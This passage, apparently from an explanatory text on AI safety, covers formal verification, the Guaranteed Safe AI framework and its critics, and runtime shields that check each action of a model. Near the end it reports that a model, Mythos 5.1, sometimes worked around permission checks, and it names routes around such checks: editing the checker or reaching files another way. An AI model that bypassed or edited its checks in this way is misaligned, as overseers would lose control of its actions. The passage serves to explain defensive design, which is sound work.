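A small deviation from the reference model is only as reassuring as the reference model itself. Wei and colleagues allow a reference that is trusted because of long use and testing, but that use and testing may not have included the rare inputs that matter for a "never" claim. If the old model would delete the files on one of those inputs, a new model that always gives the same output would delete them too.

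### Guaranteed safety and its critics

All these proofs are about a model's outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving claims about the effects of those outputs. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Others can check this proof.

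Researchers already divide the work in a similar way for machines that contain a neural network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from the safety claim about the whole system and derives a condition that the network must meet. A neural network verifier checks that condition, and a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, handles the rest of the proof.

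In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model of the world behind it is accurate. He argues that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model in enough detail, that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough, and that more advanced AI is unlikely to remove these limits in time.

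Dalrymple and colleagues accept the first point, since they explicitly define the guarantee relative to a world model. One reply to the second is that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict exactly what will. For example, it can allow an aircraft any turn rate within a range. Julian and Kochenderfer's collision-avoidance proof was this kind of claim about the world, though it failed once they allowed larger position errors. A more cautious world model is more likely to be true, but the verifier has to rule out more cases.

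Dickson's objection is therefore stronger against some claims than others. A file system is software, and an engineer can state exactly what each of its commands does, so a world model for "never destroys data on this server" is feasible. No comparable model exists for "never helps anyone make a biological weapon", because that claim depends on biology, on what people already know, and on what they later do with an answer.

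### Checking each action before it happens

For a claim about actions, an engineer can make the system safe without proving anything about the model. The model $f$ proposes an action, and a separate program checks it. If the action fails the check, the system does something safe instead, such as asking a person:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the check permits } f(x) \text{ on input } x \\ \text{ask} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

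Suppose the check on the four-input controller blocks every deletion when *approved* = no. The controller still proposes its one deletion, but the system asks a person. The whole system therefore never deletes without approval, because either the check permitted the action, in which case it was not an unapproved deletion, or the system asked. This proof does not depend on $f$, so it would also hold for a language model that nobody understands, and it would still hold after retraining.

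Some dangers build up over several steps, and a check on the next step alone would miss them. Suppose a tank holds 10 litres, and a valve, once open, stays open for three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres a second. If the valve opens at 8 litres, the tank won't overflow in the first second, but it may in the next, when the valve can't yet be closed. A correct check allows the valve to open only at 4 litres or less, because up to 6 litres may flow in before it closes.

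Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how a program can construct such checks, which they call shields. It starts from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. Let $W_0$ be all the states in which nothing forbidden has happened. The program repeatedly removes states from which the system could no longer guarantee safety:

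$$W_{i+1} = \{ s \in W_i : \exists \text{ action } a \;\; \forall \text{ responses } e, \;\; \text{next}(s, a, e) \in W_i \}$$

A state stays in the safe set only if some action keeps the system in the set however the environment responds. Once no more states can be removed, the shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to a state still in the set. It can either give the model a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the model chooses it. The computation required depends on the size of the environment model, not on the number of weights in the network.

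The guarantee holds only if every action goes through the check. The proof doesn't cover an agent that can work around a permission check, edit the checking program, or reach the files by another route. Mythos 5.1, for example, sometimes worked around permission checks. Engineers therefore have to run the check where the model can't change it and give the model no other access to the files. Whether they have done so is a question about ordinary software, which is usually easier to verify than a large neural network.

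The check must also be able to detect violations. A program can detect a delete command but can't reliably detect a misleading answer, so shields don't avoid the specification problem. The information the check relies on, such as the value of *approved*, has to be true too.

Finally, blocking an action must itself be safe. Asking a person before deleting files only causes a delay, but a controller that stops giving instructions to an aircraft leaves it on its present course, which may be dangerous. The construction of $W$ therefore keeps only states from which a safe action is always available, provided that the environment model is correct. If it removes the system's starting state, no shield can guarantee safety in that model, and the engineer has to change the system, for example by fitting a faster valve or a larger tank.
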